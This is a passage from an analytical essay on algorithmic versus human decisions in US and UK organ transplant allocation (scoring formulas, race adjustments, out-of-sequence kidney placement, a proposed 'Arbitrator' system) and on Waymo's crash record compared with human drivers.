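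Robinson also thinks numbers can act as a "moral anesthetic." A hospital can tell a family that another patient had a higher score, which sounds like a medical fact, even though several people needed the kidney and the rules favored someone else. Many scholars see only harm in this, but he thinks it also helps people act when every option is tragic. This seems right as long as somebody outside the hospital keeps asking where the numbers came from.

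His main criticism is that a fair ranking doesn't help people who never get onto the list. Regulators grade hospitals on how well their transplant patients do, so a hospital has a reason to turn away someone who lives far away or has nobody to look after them at home. He heard one surgeon say, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world." People make these decisions before the formula ranks anyone.

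### The move to a single score

OPTN had planned to remove boundaries like the one that can send Ruth from first to last. Its new system, "continuous distribution," would replace the classes with one score for each candidate that combined everything about her and the organ. OPTN (2025) was still developing this for kidneys in January 2025. In July 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, stopped the work until OPTN had dealt with organs that go to patients out of sequence. One committee member complained that the two efforts could have continued at the same time. In November OPTN (2025) still listed the project as paused, so kidney allocation still uses classes and points.

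Lungs have had a single score since 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the weights before and after a disputed change in 2026:

| Part of the score | From 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival over five years after one | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18, or a past living donor | 25 | 23.6 |
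| Distance from the donor | 10 | 15 |

Even a change that looks this small can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose Carl, who is sicker, has 45 points before distance is counted and Dora has 41. Carl gets 20 percent of the distance points because his hospital is far from the donor, while Dora gets 50 percent. Under the old weights, Carl leads by 47 to 46. Under the new ones, if those percentages stay the same, Dora leads by 46.2 to 45.5.

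OPTN's board made the change as an emergency measure on November 20, 2025, in response to an HRSA directive (OPTN, 2026). In an early analysis, HRSA had found that more organs were going to patients out of sequence after the 2023 score was introduced. Officials expected shorter distances to simplify the process and improve compliance with the list. The new weights took effect on May 7, 2026, before the public could comment on them.

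Most of the comments in early June were hostile. The directors of lung transplant programs in California and Washington State wrote that the change would harm patients and had gone ahead over the objections of OPTN's own lung committee. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, quotes a record of that committee voting unanimously against changing the points. Several commenters endorsed the foundation's letter warning that early modeling suggested more deaths among high-risk patients. Neeraj Sinha partly changed his mind in favor of the new weights. He now thought that, although more people might die waiting at first, the weights might discourage hospitals from keeping patients on the list until they were extremely ill.

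The kidney rules came out of ten years of forecasts and public meetings, but the board changed the lung rules in a single vote. The computer applied both sets equally accurately, which complicates the view that people should set the rules and machines should apply them.

### What happened to deaths on the waiting list

Two earlier changes are the usual evidence that formulas save lives. Until 2002, a liver patient's place on the US list depended partly on time waited and partly on signs that doctors graded themselves, such as confusion or fluid in the abdomen. A patient in intensive care could also move up, so a doctor who wanted to help had several ways to do it. In February 2002 the network switched most adults to a score called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which estimated the risk of dying within three months from three blood tests:

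3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a pigment that a failing liver does not clear, INR measures how slowly blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. A patient with a bilirubin of 2, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1 scores about 14. A patient with values of 10, 2.5 and 2 scores about 32 and ranks well ahead, even if she joined the list more recently. In the formula's first year, deaths on the waiting list fell modestly, and survival soon after a transplant stayed about the same. OPTN has since revised the formula, and hospitals can ask for a different score when blood tests understate a patient's risk.

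The lung score introduced in May 2005 combined the risk of dying without a transplant with expected survival after one. Deaths on the lung list then fell much more sharply. But the old system had ranked lung patients mainly by time on the list, so the score mostly replaced a queue rather than anyone's judgment. The fall in deaths is therefore good evidence that ranking by urgency prevents more deaths than ranking by waiting time, but little evidence about whether a formula does better than a doctor who can also see which patients are most urgent.

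Comparing the number of deaths before and after a rule change is also less informative than it seems. When waiting time earned priority, people with mild disease had a reason to join the list early, and once it stopped doing so, many did not join. Suppose a list has 200 very ill people, half of whom die in a year, and 800 people with mild disease, 5 percent of whom die, for a total of 140 deaths. If a new rule leads the 800 to stay off the list, the count drops to 100, a fall of 29 percent, even if the rule has saved no one. Meanwhile, the death rate on the list rises from 14 to 50 percent, which a critic could cite as evidence that the rule was a disaster. Changes in surgery, intensive care and the supply of organs further complicate the comparison.

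The same caution applies to the 2023 lung score. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, reports that early studies found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, but these studies also compare two periods, and a new formula with an earlier one.

A study of heart transplant candidates avoids some of these problems by ranking the same patients in two ways. The current system puts adults into six groups, based partly on the devices their doctors use to support the heart, and hospitals can ask for exceptions. Grace Lyden and colleagues built a score from five blood tests and four kinds of device. According to HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026), they drew on records of all adult candidates from January 2019 to August 2025. Given one candidate who soon died without a transplant and one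 who did not, the score would rate the first as sicker about 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the current groups.

The researchers then reran the lists for 45,530 donor hearts. The candidate at the top of the existing list had an 11.2 percent risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant, compared with 15.7 percent for the candidate at the top of the new list. The score therefore seems better at finding the sickest patients, including among those whose hospitals had obtained exceptions. One of the researchers thinks it could save more lives. That is still a forecast, because nobody received a heart under the new ranking, and the sickest patient does not always gain the most from a transplant.

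### The race adjustment

Doctors use the level of creatinine in the blood to estimate how well the kidneys are filtering, because measuring filtration directly is slow. An equation from 1999, and another that largely replaced it after 2009, raised the estimate for Black patients because Black participants in the original studies had, on average, more creatinine in their blood at the same level of kidney function. The newer equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159.

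An adult who is not on dialysis can start earning waiting time only when her estimate falls to 20 or below. A Black patient whose result was 18 before the adjustment would have had an official estimate of 20.9, so her time would not have started. If two years passed before her estimate fell far enough or she needed dialysis, she would have lost two points. In the example of Ana, Ben and Ruth, less than one point separates first from last.

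Doctors and medical students had criticized the race adjustment for years before a task force of two US kidney organizations recommended an equation without race in 2021. OPTN prohibited race-based estimates from July 27, 2022. From January 5, 2023, more than 23 years after the first equation appeared, it allowed hospitals to restore lost waiting time, though this could not help patients who had already died waiting.

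The correction did help people who were still on the list. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* discusses a 2026 study in which Black candidates received more transplants after the correction and candidates of other races did not receive fewer. This is encouraging but slightly puzzling, since each kidney can go to only one person. A growing supply of kidneys could explain it, or the loss to other candidates may have been spread too thinly to detect. A specialist told ConsultantLive that the greater challenge was still getting onto the list, which is also Robinson's criticism.

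A human reviewer would almost certainly have missed the error in an individual case. The patient's doctor used the same equation, saw an ordinary number and had probably learned in medical school that the adjustment was correct. People found the fault when they read the equation and asked why it included race. If each doctor had made the same adjustment by instinct, the error would have been much harder to find, and there would be no record for calculating how much time each patient was owed.

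The National Academies proposed a different remedy in 2022, which was to stop counting any waiting time before dialysis. That would have removed this source of error from the ranking, along with the advantage patients get when their doctors refer them early. Other researchers objected that it would weaken the incentive to transplant patients before they need dialysis, even though patients tend to do better with a transplant at that stage.

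Race also affected the donor's side of the formula. According to the American Kidney Fund, a patient charity, the old KDPI rated kidneys from Black donors up to 20 percent worse because of race, and did the same for donors with hepatitis C. A kidney that should have scored 70 percent could therefore have scored 90 and gone only to people willing to accept the riskiest kidneys. OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee argued that race was a poor substitute for genetic information, and that better drugs had made the hepatitis penalty outdated. The new version took effect in October 2024, almost ten years after the kidney rules that relied on the old one.

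A surgeon could have ignored the KDPI and judged such a kidney on its own merits, so a human had a better chance of catching this fault. But she would have had to know that race caused the poor score. Removing race from the formula could also make it less accurate, because race may have been an imperfect proxy for variants of the APOL1 gene that affect how long a kidney lasts. Testing each donor for the gene would be fairer and more accurate, but in November 2025 a member of the kidney committee said that donors were tested only as part of a research study.

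### Britain's liver score

*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the UK has used a Transplant Benefit Score to allocate livers since 2019. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict how much longer the patient would live with the transplant than without it. But it counts only the first five years, which puts younger patients at a disadvantage.

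Suppose a 30-year-old would live for an average of 3 of the next 5 years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, while a 65-year-old would live for 1.5 without and 4.2 with. The score counts 1.8 extra years for the younger patient and 2.7 for the older, so the older patient gets the liver. If the transplant would give the younger patient 30 more years and the older patient 10, the score leaves out most of the difference. There is a case for a short horizon, because predictions become less reliable further ahead and many people would object to always putting the young first. But the American kidney planners debated in public how much to favour the young, whereas here the choice of five years, which looks technical, settled much of that question.

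British liver specialists pointed out in 2023 that the formula could predict that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient who didn't have cancer. Having cancer could therefore lower a patient's priority. One likely reason is that hospitals put cancer patients on the list only if their tumors were small, and many of these patients had livers that still worked fairly well. A model trained on their records could easily associate cancer with longer survival.

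A young patient's family and the press brought the age problem to wide attention in the same year. The score had then been in use for about four years, so any remedy would come at least that long after its introduction.

A human might well have done better here. Any liver specialist knows that a tumor does not prolong life, and would have rejected the prediction if she had seen it next to the prediction for the same patient without cancer. But she was more likely to see only a single total calculated from 28 facts, and nothing about it looked wrong. Someone deciding between the 30-year-old and the 65-year-old would also have considered survival beyond five years, though she might have given it too much weight.

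In a 2022 survey by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, most British respondents supported using AI to help allocate livers, and they put accuracy, consistency and impartiality ahead of being able to interpret the decision. The cancer error suggests that these aims are harder to separate than the question implies. The score treated cancer consistently but inaccurately, and it took people who could interpret the score to find the error.

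## What happens when people depart from the organ formula

The computer's ranking determines only the order in which patients are offered an organ. Surgeons can still refuse an organ, doctors can ask for a patient to move up, and the procurement organization (the local nonprofit that recovers organs and makes the offers) can skip part of the list. American transplant records can therefore show how people use their discretion after a formula has ranked the patients, but not what would happen without any discretion, since somebody has to notice that a kidney is damaged or that a patient has pneumonia.

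### Refusing a kidney

A hospital can decline a kidney offer without telling the patient. *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* (Husain, King and colleagues, 2019) followed 280,041 American adults who had at least one kidney offer between 2008 and 2015. It counted only kidneys that someone lower on the list eventually received, so another hospital had judged each one good enough to transplant. By the end of 2015, 25,967 of the patients had died on the waiting list after a median of 16 offers, while those who received a deceased-donor kidney had a median of 17.

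So the patients who died had received offers, but that doesn't prove that the refusals caused their deaths. They were older than the patients who got a kidney, and 59 percent of them had diabetes, compared with 36 percent of recipients, so a transplant might have helped some of them very little. Still, the hospitals' stated reasons are hard to accept without question. Hospitals blamed the quality of the organ or donor for 93 percent of all refusals, and for 87 percent of refusals even among the best tenth of kidneys. The problem has also continued. HealthDay's *Kidney transplant rate increasing but efficiency of allocation system low* (2025) reports that 7.4 percent of the 180,039 adults with at least one offer in a later study, covering 2015 to 2022, died on the list.

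A surgeon can be right to refuse a kidney for her own patient even when many such refusals waste it. Suppose a kidney would probably last eight years, and the patient at the top of the list can expect to be offered a 12-year kidney within a few months, so refusing is good for that patient. The 200th patient faces four more years of dialysis and would be much better off with the eight-year kidney. But if 30 hospitals take 40 minutes each to refuse, the kidney will have spent 20 hours on ice by the time it is offered to him, and his surgeon will have a good reason to refuse it too.

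Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate*, found that about 20 percent of the kidneys in their records were discarded. Among kidneys that none of the first 100 patients had taken, 58 percent were discarded. Part of that difference must come from the quality of the kidneys, because the worst ones are refused most often.

The grades that lead hospitals to turn away risky patients also make them cautious about which organs they accept. The American Society of Nephrology points out that most transplant programs exceed 90 percent on one-year survival, so even a small drop can affect a program's standing. A patient who dies on dialysis doesn't lower that survival rate. According to KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine shows the US organ transplant* (2026), how quickly patients get a kidney varies about 16-fold between hospitals. The Arizona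 woman had waited almost three years when she learned how much hospitals differ in what they accept. She moved to a hospital across the country and had her transplant within weeks.

Evidence from heart transplants suggests that some patients die because of this caution. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* describes a study of 9,628 heart candidates, in which hospitals accepted from 12 to 62 percent of the offers for their first-ranked patients. Each 10 percent increase in a hospital's acceptance rate was associated with a 27 percent lower death rate on its waiting list, and transplant patients at hospitals that accepted more hearts did no worse over five years. Those hospitals may also be better in other ways, which might explain part of the lower death rate, but accepting more hearts does not appear to have harmed their patients.

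Refusals can also change the order of patients, which the transplant team is not supposed to decide. A hospital with several patients near the top of the list can decline a kidney for the first and accept it for the fourth, a practice researchers call "list diving." *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys to Candidates* notes that in some isolated areas one hospital's patients make up the entire local list, which gives that hospital complete discretion over the order. A hospital may have a good medical reason for list diving, but OPTN does not track whether it does, according to *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*.

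### Asking for an exception

Doctors can also influence the facts that the formula uses. Under the old liver rules, patients in intensive care got priority, and in 2003 the University of Illinois paid $2 million to settle claims that its hospital had put liver patients in intensive care unnecessarily to get them transplants sooner. The MELD score, which relies on blood tests, made this harder but did not end it. Germany used the same score, and in 2012 a scandal broke there over doctors in Göttingen who had falsely reported that patients were on dialysis, which raises the score.

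Heart allocation still depends partly on treatment. Until 2018 the United States had three priority groups. Many patients were in the top group because their hospitals had requested exceptions, and others were fairly stable and had mechanical pumps, according to *Use of mechanical circulatory support and survival for heart and heart-kidney transplant*. The six groups that replaced those three give high priority to patients on temporary devices. Doctors then used these devices more often, and patients who had them got hearts faster.

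This may mean that the sickest patients now come first, as the reform intended. But a formula that counts a treatment as a sign of illness also gives doctors a reason to provide it, so some may have chosen a device partly for the priority it brought, even though such devices can cause bleeding and strokes. The records look much the same either way, because a doctor who fears that her patient will die waiting can probably find a sincere medical reason for a balloon pump.

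Exceptions can also reveal a fault in the rule. Patients with congenital heart disease or an abnormally thick heart muscle often needed exceptions under the old groups. The new groups serve them better, and many no longer need exceptions. If hospitals keep requesting exceptions for the same kind of patient, the committee should probably change the rule. That would help patients whose doctors are less persistent.

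### Skipping the list

In the spring of 2024, 15-year-old Marcus Edsall-Parr was first on the list for a kidney after waiting nearly a decade. It went to a middle-aged man 3,557 places below him. His case opens a New York Times investigation, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025). The reporters found that, over five years, more than 1,200 people died after getting close to the top of a list and being skipped. Their doctors might have refused the organs anyway, but never had the chance to consider them.

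Out-of-sequence allocation means offering an organ to someone other than the next candidate on the match run. It was once a rare emergency measure, but its share of transplants from deceased donors rose from about 2 percent in 2016 to nearly 20 percent in 2024, according to FedScoop's *HHS launches public dashboard for organ donations occurring out of order*. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* reports that in 2022 and 2023, some procurement organizations never placed a kidney this way, while one did so for 43 percent of its kidneys.

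The organizations also started skipping patients much earlier in the list. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, found that the median place of the first skip on the match run moved from 466 in 2020 to 29 in 2024. To see who gained, they looked at 4,313 donors with one kidney given to a patient in the normal order and the other given out of sequence. This is a good comparison because two kidneys from one donor are usually of similar quality.

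| | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's median place on the match run | 9 | 462 |
| Median time on ice | 19.4 hours | 24.1 hours |
| Recipient had never needed dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median time on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Recipient had private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Recipient had a college degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
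| Recipient was Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |

The difference in dialysis time is partly unavoidable, because the formula ranks people higher the longer they have waited. But no rule gives priority for private insurance or a degree. Patients with either may have had doctors who put them on the list early, or hospitals with the staff to respond to a sudden offer. The Times also found more than a dozen hospitals with "hot lists" of preferred patients, according to *Organ groups, hospitals skirt transplant waiting lists* in Becker's Hospital Review. An out-of-sequence offer often goes to a hospital rather than to a named patient, so the hospital can choose which patient gets the organ.

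### Whether skipping saves kidneys

Procurement organizations defend the practice as a way to save organs. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher, told CU Anschutz that they are "just trying to find a home" for a kidney that might otherwise go unused. If they correctly predict that the kidney would otherwise go unused, skipping the list seems completely defensible morally. It harms nobody, because the patients at the top would not have received that kidney anyway. It also gets one more person off dialysis and moves everyone below him up the list.

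The organizations did tend to skip the list for kidneys at higher risk of going unused, but many of those kidneys were probably not about to be lost. In *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which donors' kidneys would go unused. Using information available when surgeons recovered the organs, it estimated an average risk of 22 percent for kidneys that went to patients in order, 40 percent for those placed out of sequence and 72 percent for those that nobody used. Only a third of the out-of-sequence kidneys from 2022 and 2023 had already been refused 100 or more times.

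The paired kidneys are harder for the defense to explain. A hospital high on the list had just accepted the first kidney, so it was an obvious place to offer the second. Only 14 percent of the second kidneys went there, and most of the rest traveled farther. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital may not want to take the same risk twice, or that one kidney may have damage that the other lacks and that the national data do not show. (Right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and are harder to transplant, made up 58 percent of those placed out of sequence.) These reasons may explain some cases, but it is hard to believe they explain a 17-fold increase in four years.

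The federal regulator, HRSA, rejects the defense. Its *Staying Compliant*, a notice to procurement organizations, points out that more organs have gone unused as skipping has become more common, and that organizations that skip more also tend to lose more organs. This is weak evidence, because an organization that recovers many kidneys from old or sick donors would both skip more and lose more, even if each skip helped.

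Saving a kidney requires a fast offer but not a free choice of patient. In *Out of Sequence Offers*, Ashlagi and Roth (2026) propose a list that changes as information about the organ arrives, including refusals by hospitals. If a hospital refuses a kidney for several of its patients at once, the kidney probably has something wrong with it. One such refusal before surgeons recover the organ raises the chance that nobody will use it from 28 to 35 percent, and such refusals from five hospitals raise it to 88 percent. A refusal for a single patient lowers the chance to 12 percent, perhaps because the hospital had already decided that the kidney was good enough for someone.

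Once a kidney looked likely to go to waste, the computer could offer it to several hospitals at once and give it to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital said yes. Britain does something similar, with a fast-track offer to all its kidney centers after a few refusals. But Britain has only 12 centers and the United States has more than 200, so American offers would have to go out in batches. Surgeons would also spend time assessing kidneys they didn't get. Still, a case study in the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Advancements in Action* reports that the rate of unused kidneys fell by 7 percent after the introduction of a faster pathway that kept to the allocation rules.

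### Scrutiny and the current rules

Oversight had been light. A committee reviewed cases in which organizations skipped patients, but closed more than 99.5 percent of them without action, usually because the organ would supposedly have gone to waste otherwise. In February 2025, after seeing a summary of the Times' findings, HRSA ordered closer oversight. In August it opened a public dashboard that shows how often each organization departs from the list.

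The dashboard showed that 15.2 percent of organs were allocated out of sequence in June 2025, according to *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* (Becker's Hospital Review). The Times counted 19 percent of transplants in 2024. If the two counts are comparable, the pressure probably helped, though the new KDPI formula may also have changed which kidneys hospitals wanted. HRSA has since dropped the monthly case reviews because they led to no meaningful action, according to its *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review*. It now relies on the dashboard and automated reports.

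Procurement organizations must currently follow the match run, and HRSA has approved no exceptions for placing organs faster. A transplant hospital that has accepted an organ may still give it to another patient if it would otherwise go to waste. A faster route may become legal for kidneys that are hard to place, and HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) describes a draft protocol for them. In January the network's board discussed letting several hospitals consider such a kidney at once while still respecting the order of the list, according to OPTN (2026). In April the policy was advancing but not yet in force.

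When the kidney committee considered a faster route in August 2025, OPTN (2025) recorded an objection that nobody could audit it, because the system doesn't reliably show how long a kidney had been on ice when an organization first offered it out of sequence. Until it does, auditors may be unable to tell from the data whether the organization was trying to save the kidney from going to waste or doing a hospital a favor.

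### Letting software decide only the clear cases

Pollack and colleagues suggest that software could decide when to skip the list, but only where the evidence is clear enough. Their system, the Arbitrator, estimates the probability *p* that one of the first 100 patients on the match run will take a kidney. If a kidney stays on the list and none of them takes it, that counts as a cost of 1. If it leaves the list although one of them would have taken it, that counts as a cost of β, for the unfairness to the patients it passed over. The expected costs are:

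- staying on the list: 1 − *p*
- skipping the list: β × *p*

Staying is at least as good when 1 − *p* is no greater than β × *p*, or equivalently, when *p* is at least 1/(1 + β).

The researchers mainly use β = 0.5, which puts the threshold at 1/1.5, or two-thirds. A kidney with an 80 percent chance of an early taker has an expected loss of 0.2 if it stays on the list and 0.4 if it comes off, so it stays. At 60 percent, the losses are 0.4 and 0.3, so the kidney comes off the list even though it would probably have found a taker. With β = 2, the threshold would be one-third, and both kidneys would stay.

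Data cannot determine β, because it expresses how much unfairness is worth accepting to save an organ. The chosen value, β = 0.5, also favors rescue more than it seems to. Only 58 percent of the kidneys that the first 100 patients turn down end up discarded, so if the goal is to avoid losing kidneys, this value treats one lost kidney as about 3.4 times as bad as one unnecessary skip.

The estimate of *p* may itself be wrong. The Arbitrator therefore uses simple rules about the donor and the kidney, looks at how often past kidneys that fit a rule found an early taker, and calculates a 99 percent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the sample. It acts only if the whole range lies on one side of two-thirds:

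- For one group of kidneys with a low KDPI and little scarring, the range is 92 to 94 percent, so they stay on the list.
- For badly scarred kidneys with a KDPI above 90.5 percent and damaged blood vessels, it is 3 to 7 percent, so they leave.
- For some kidneys with a low KDPI but noticeable scarring, it is 49 to 71 percent, which includes the threshold, so the Arbitrator defers to a person.

Two models do this separately. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, both gave the same answer for 17,121 and only one gave an answer for another 3,060, so the Arbitrator settled 93.5 percent of cases. It deferred the other 6.5 percent, where both models abstained or gave conflicting answers.

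Even when the range is narrow, the answer can be wrong for a particular kidney. If the range is 58 to 62 percent, the Arbitrator confidently skips the list, and about six times in ten it does so unnecessarily. The kidneys that only one model could settle had an average penalty of 0.28, compared with 0.20 for the deferred ones, which a more complex model decided. Requiring both models to agree would have lowered the overall penalty slightly but sent about 21 percent of kidneys to a reviewer instead of 6.5 percent.

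The possible gain is large. The test included 2,738 discarded kidneys with a KDPI below 85 percent, and the Arbitrator would have marked 1,920 of them for faster placement. Pollack and colleagues project that it could have flagged about 3,700 of the 8,418 kidneys that went unused in 2023. But its error rates imply that it would have taken more than a third of all the test kidneys off the standard list, including about 2,400 that would have been accepted early. It would therefore skip the list more often than the practice that caused the scandal did, although it would follow a published rule.

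A model trained on past decisions also learns the mistakes in them. Pollack and colleagues therefore had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare the Arbitrator's 113 rules with medical research that the agent selected. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules, sending 43 to doctors for review and considering the opposite action for eight. One of the eight rules is to skip the list for a kidney with a low KDPI if the donor's creatinine was very high and lack of oxygen was not the recorded cause of death. Surgeons have often refused such kidneys, but recent studies suggest that a sudden kidney injury in the donor does not necessarily shorten the life of the transplant.

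Checking 113 rules is far easier than checking 21,574 decisions, and the method can expose a habit that no surgeon would notice in her own cases. But the Arbitrator predicts what surgeons will accept, not how well a kidney will work. Putting kidneys from such donors back on the standard list makes sense only if surgeons also start accepting them. Otherwise, more of those kidneys could go unused. Doctors have not validated the agent's advice, and the researchers present the audit as a proof of concept.

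All these results come from old records, and no procurement organization used the Arbitrator. The 3,700 kidneys are candidates for rescue, and some might have been turned down everywhere. Guan and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that sped up offers based on KDPI but did not increase the number of kidneys used. The test also included no human reviewers. The more complex model reviewed the deferred kidneys instead and got about 70 percent of them right, and people might do better or worse.

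The Arbitrator also decides only whether a kidney should leave the list. Pollack and colleagues leave the choice of recipient to future work. If the kidney then went to a hospital that could give it to anyone on its hot list, patients would still have the same complaint.

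## Whether driverless cars do better than human drivers

Cars allow a more direct test than organ lists do, because people and machines drive the same streets at the same time. But their crash reports are hard to compare, because minor scrapes are reported more often for driverless cars. Until June 2025, if a driverless car scraped its underside while entering a parking lot, its operator had to report this to federal regulators as a crash, whereas a person who does the same thing usually tells nobody.

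### What a fair comparison needs

Reported crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The company had put many more cars on the road, so the total is a poor measure of how well they drive. Per million miles, Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. That fall is also hard to interpret, because regulators raised the damage threshold for reporting crashes during that period.

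Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. Roughly half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. A fair comparison must therefore leave out driverless cars' trivial contacts and add human drivers' unreported crashes. For example, if the police hear about only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, an analyst can divide the reported human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent.

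The comparison also depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless car that collides with a human driver after 100 miles has done as well as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the figure of one crash per 200 miles.

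The last requirement is to compare driverless cars and human drivers on the same roads. Otherwise, a company could beat a national average by choosing quiet streets. Waymo estimates that, in the areas where it operates, human drivers have about 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and about 2 in Phoenix. For its comparison, Waymo uses crash records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. People crash more per mile late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage records for human drivers are annual averages.

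### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark is the crash rate expected of human drivers over the same distance on comparable roads. Waymo reports these rates per million miles, whoever was at fault:

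| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo (or the benchmark driver's car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Readers can check the last row by hand. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes (3.77 × 271.3). Waymo had about 182 (0.67 × 271.3), which is 841 fewer.

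The benchmark in that row is corrected for unreported crashes. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, the difference would shrink to about 514 crashes, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent lower than the human rate, instead of 82 percent. The result doesn't depend on this correction. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, where the difference is just as large.

Serious crashes are so rare that some analysts are uneasy about the numbers, according to Quartz. Waymo's percentages imply about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Luck could have kept the count low, but a count of three would be unlikely if the long-run average were above about nine, and even nine would be 84 percent below the human benchmark. The count is therefore enough to show that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers would, but not exactly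 how many fewer.

### Where the advantage is large and where it is small

The injury crashes divide up very unevenly by type. These are the main groups in Waymo's figures:

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |
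| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% lower |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| Following from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% lower |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |

Sparrow and Howard's argument against human driving depends on the danger to other people, which the rows for pedestrians and cyclists measure most closely. In those rows, the average human driver is roughly 7 to 13 times as dangerous as a driverless car, which is within the range where their comparison with drunk driving seemed fair.

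Waymo's record is weakest on front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of its injury crashes. In most of them, another vehicle ran into the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, half the time while it was waiting at a stop sign or a light. Only one, the crash with the girl in Santa Monica, involved a moving Waymo that hit a vehicle or a pedestrian and could plausibly bear some responsibility.

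*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that, across all American operators together, driverless cars in the more severe rear-end crashes were the striking vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Among human drivers the two roles balance, because every rear-end crash between two cars has one driver who strikes and one who is struck.

A car can get rear-ended because it braked for no good reason, and Understanding AI found a couple of cases where a Waymo may have done this, including one where it stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have been there. If this were common, Waymo's cars should get rear-ended more often per mile than human drivers do. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) estimates that they get rear-ended 40 percent less often. The sample had only 13 such crashes, so the true figure could be anywhere from 65 percent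 less to slightly more. Waymo's cars therefore seem far less likely than human drivers to hit the car in front, and at worst about as likely to get hit from behind.

Waymo showed no clear advantage in head-on crashes either. It had 9 that set off an airbag, against 13 expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Checks from outside the company

The most useful independent study so far is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They started with 977 incidents that operators had reported to federal regulators from 2021 to 2024, and removed those that didn't happen on a public road, weren't crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736 with a usable description, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the side of the car. They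 answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, a difference of 68 percent. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost exactly what Waymo finds with its own method. The IIHS researchers did not correct for crashes that people fail to report, and they counted every uncertain case against Waymo, so their estimate probably understates Waymo's advantage.

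Results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in about half a million miles, so it means very little. The gap in San Francisco was probably smaller because Waymo drove in the dense city itself, while the human figures also covered Oakland and the surrounding suburbs, where driving is easier. Waymo's own benchmark corrects for this, and the correction seems right, though it favors the company.

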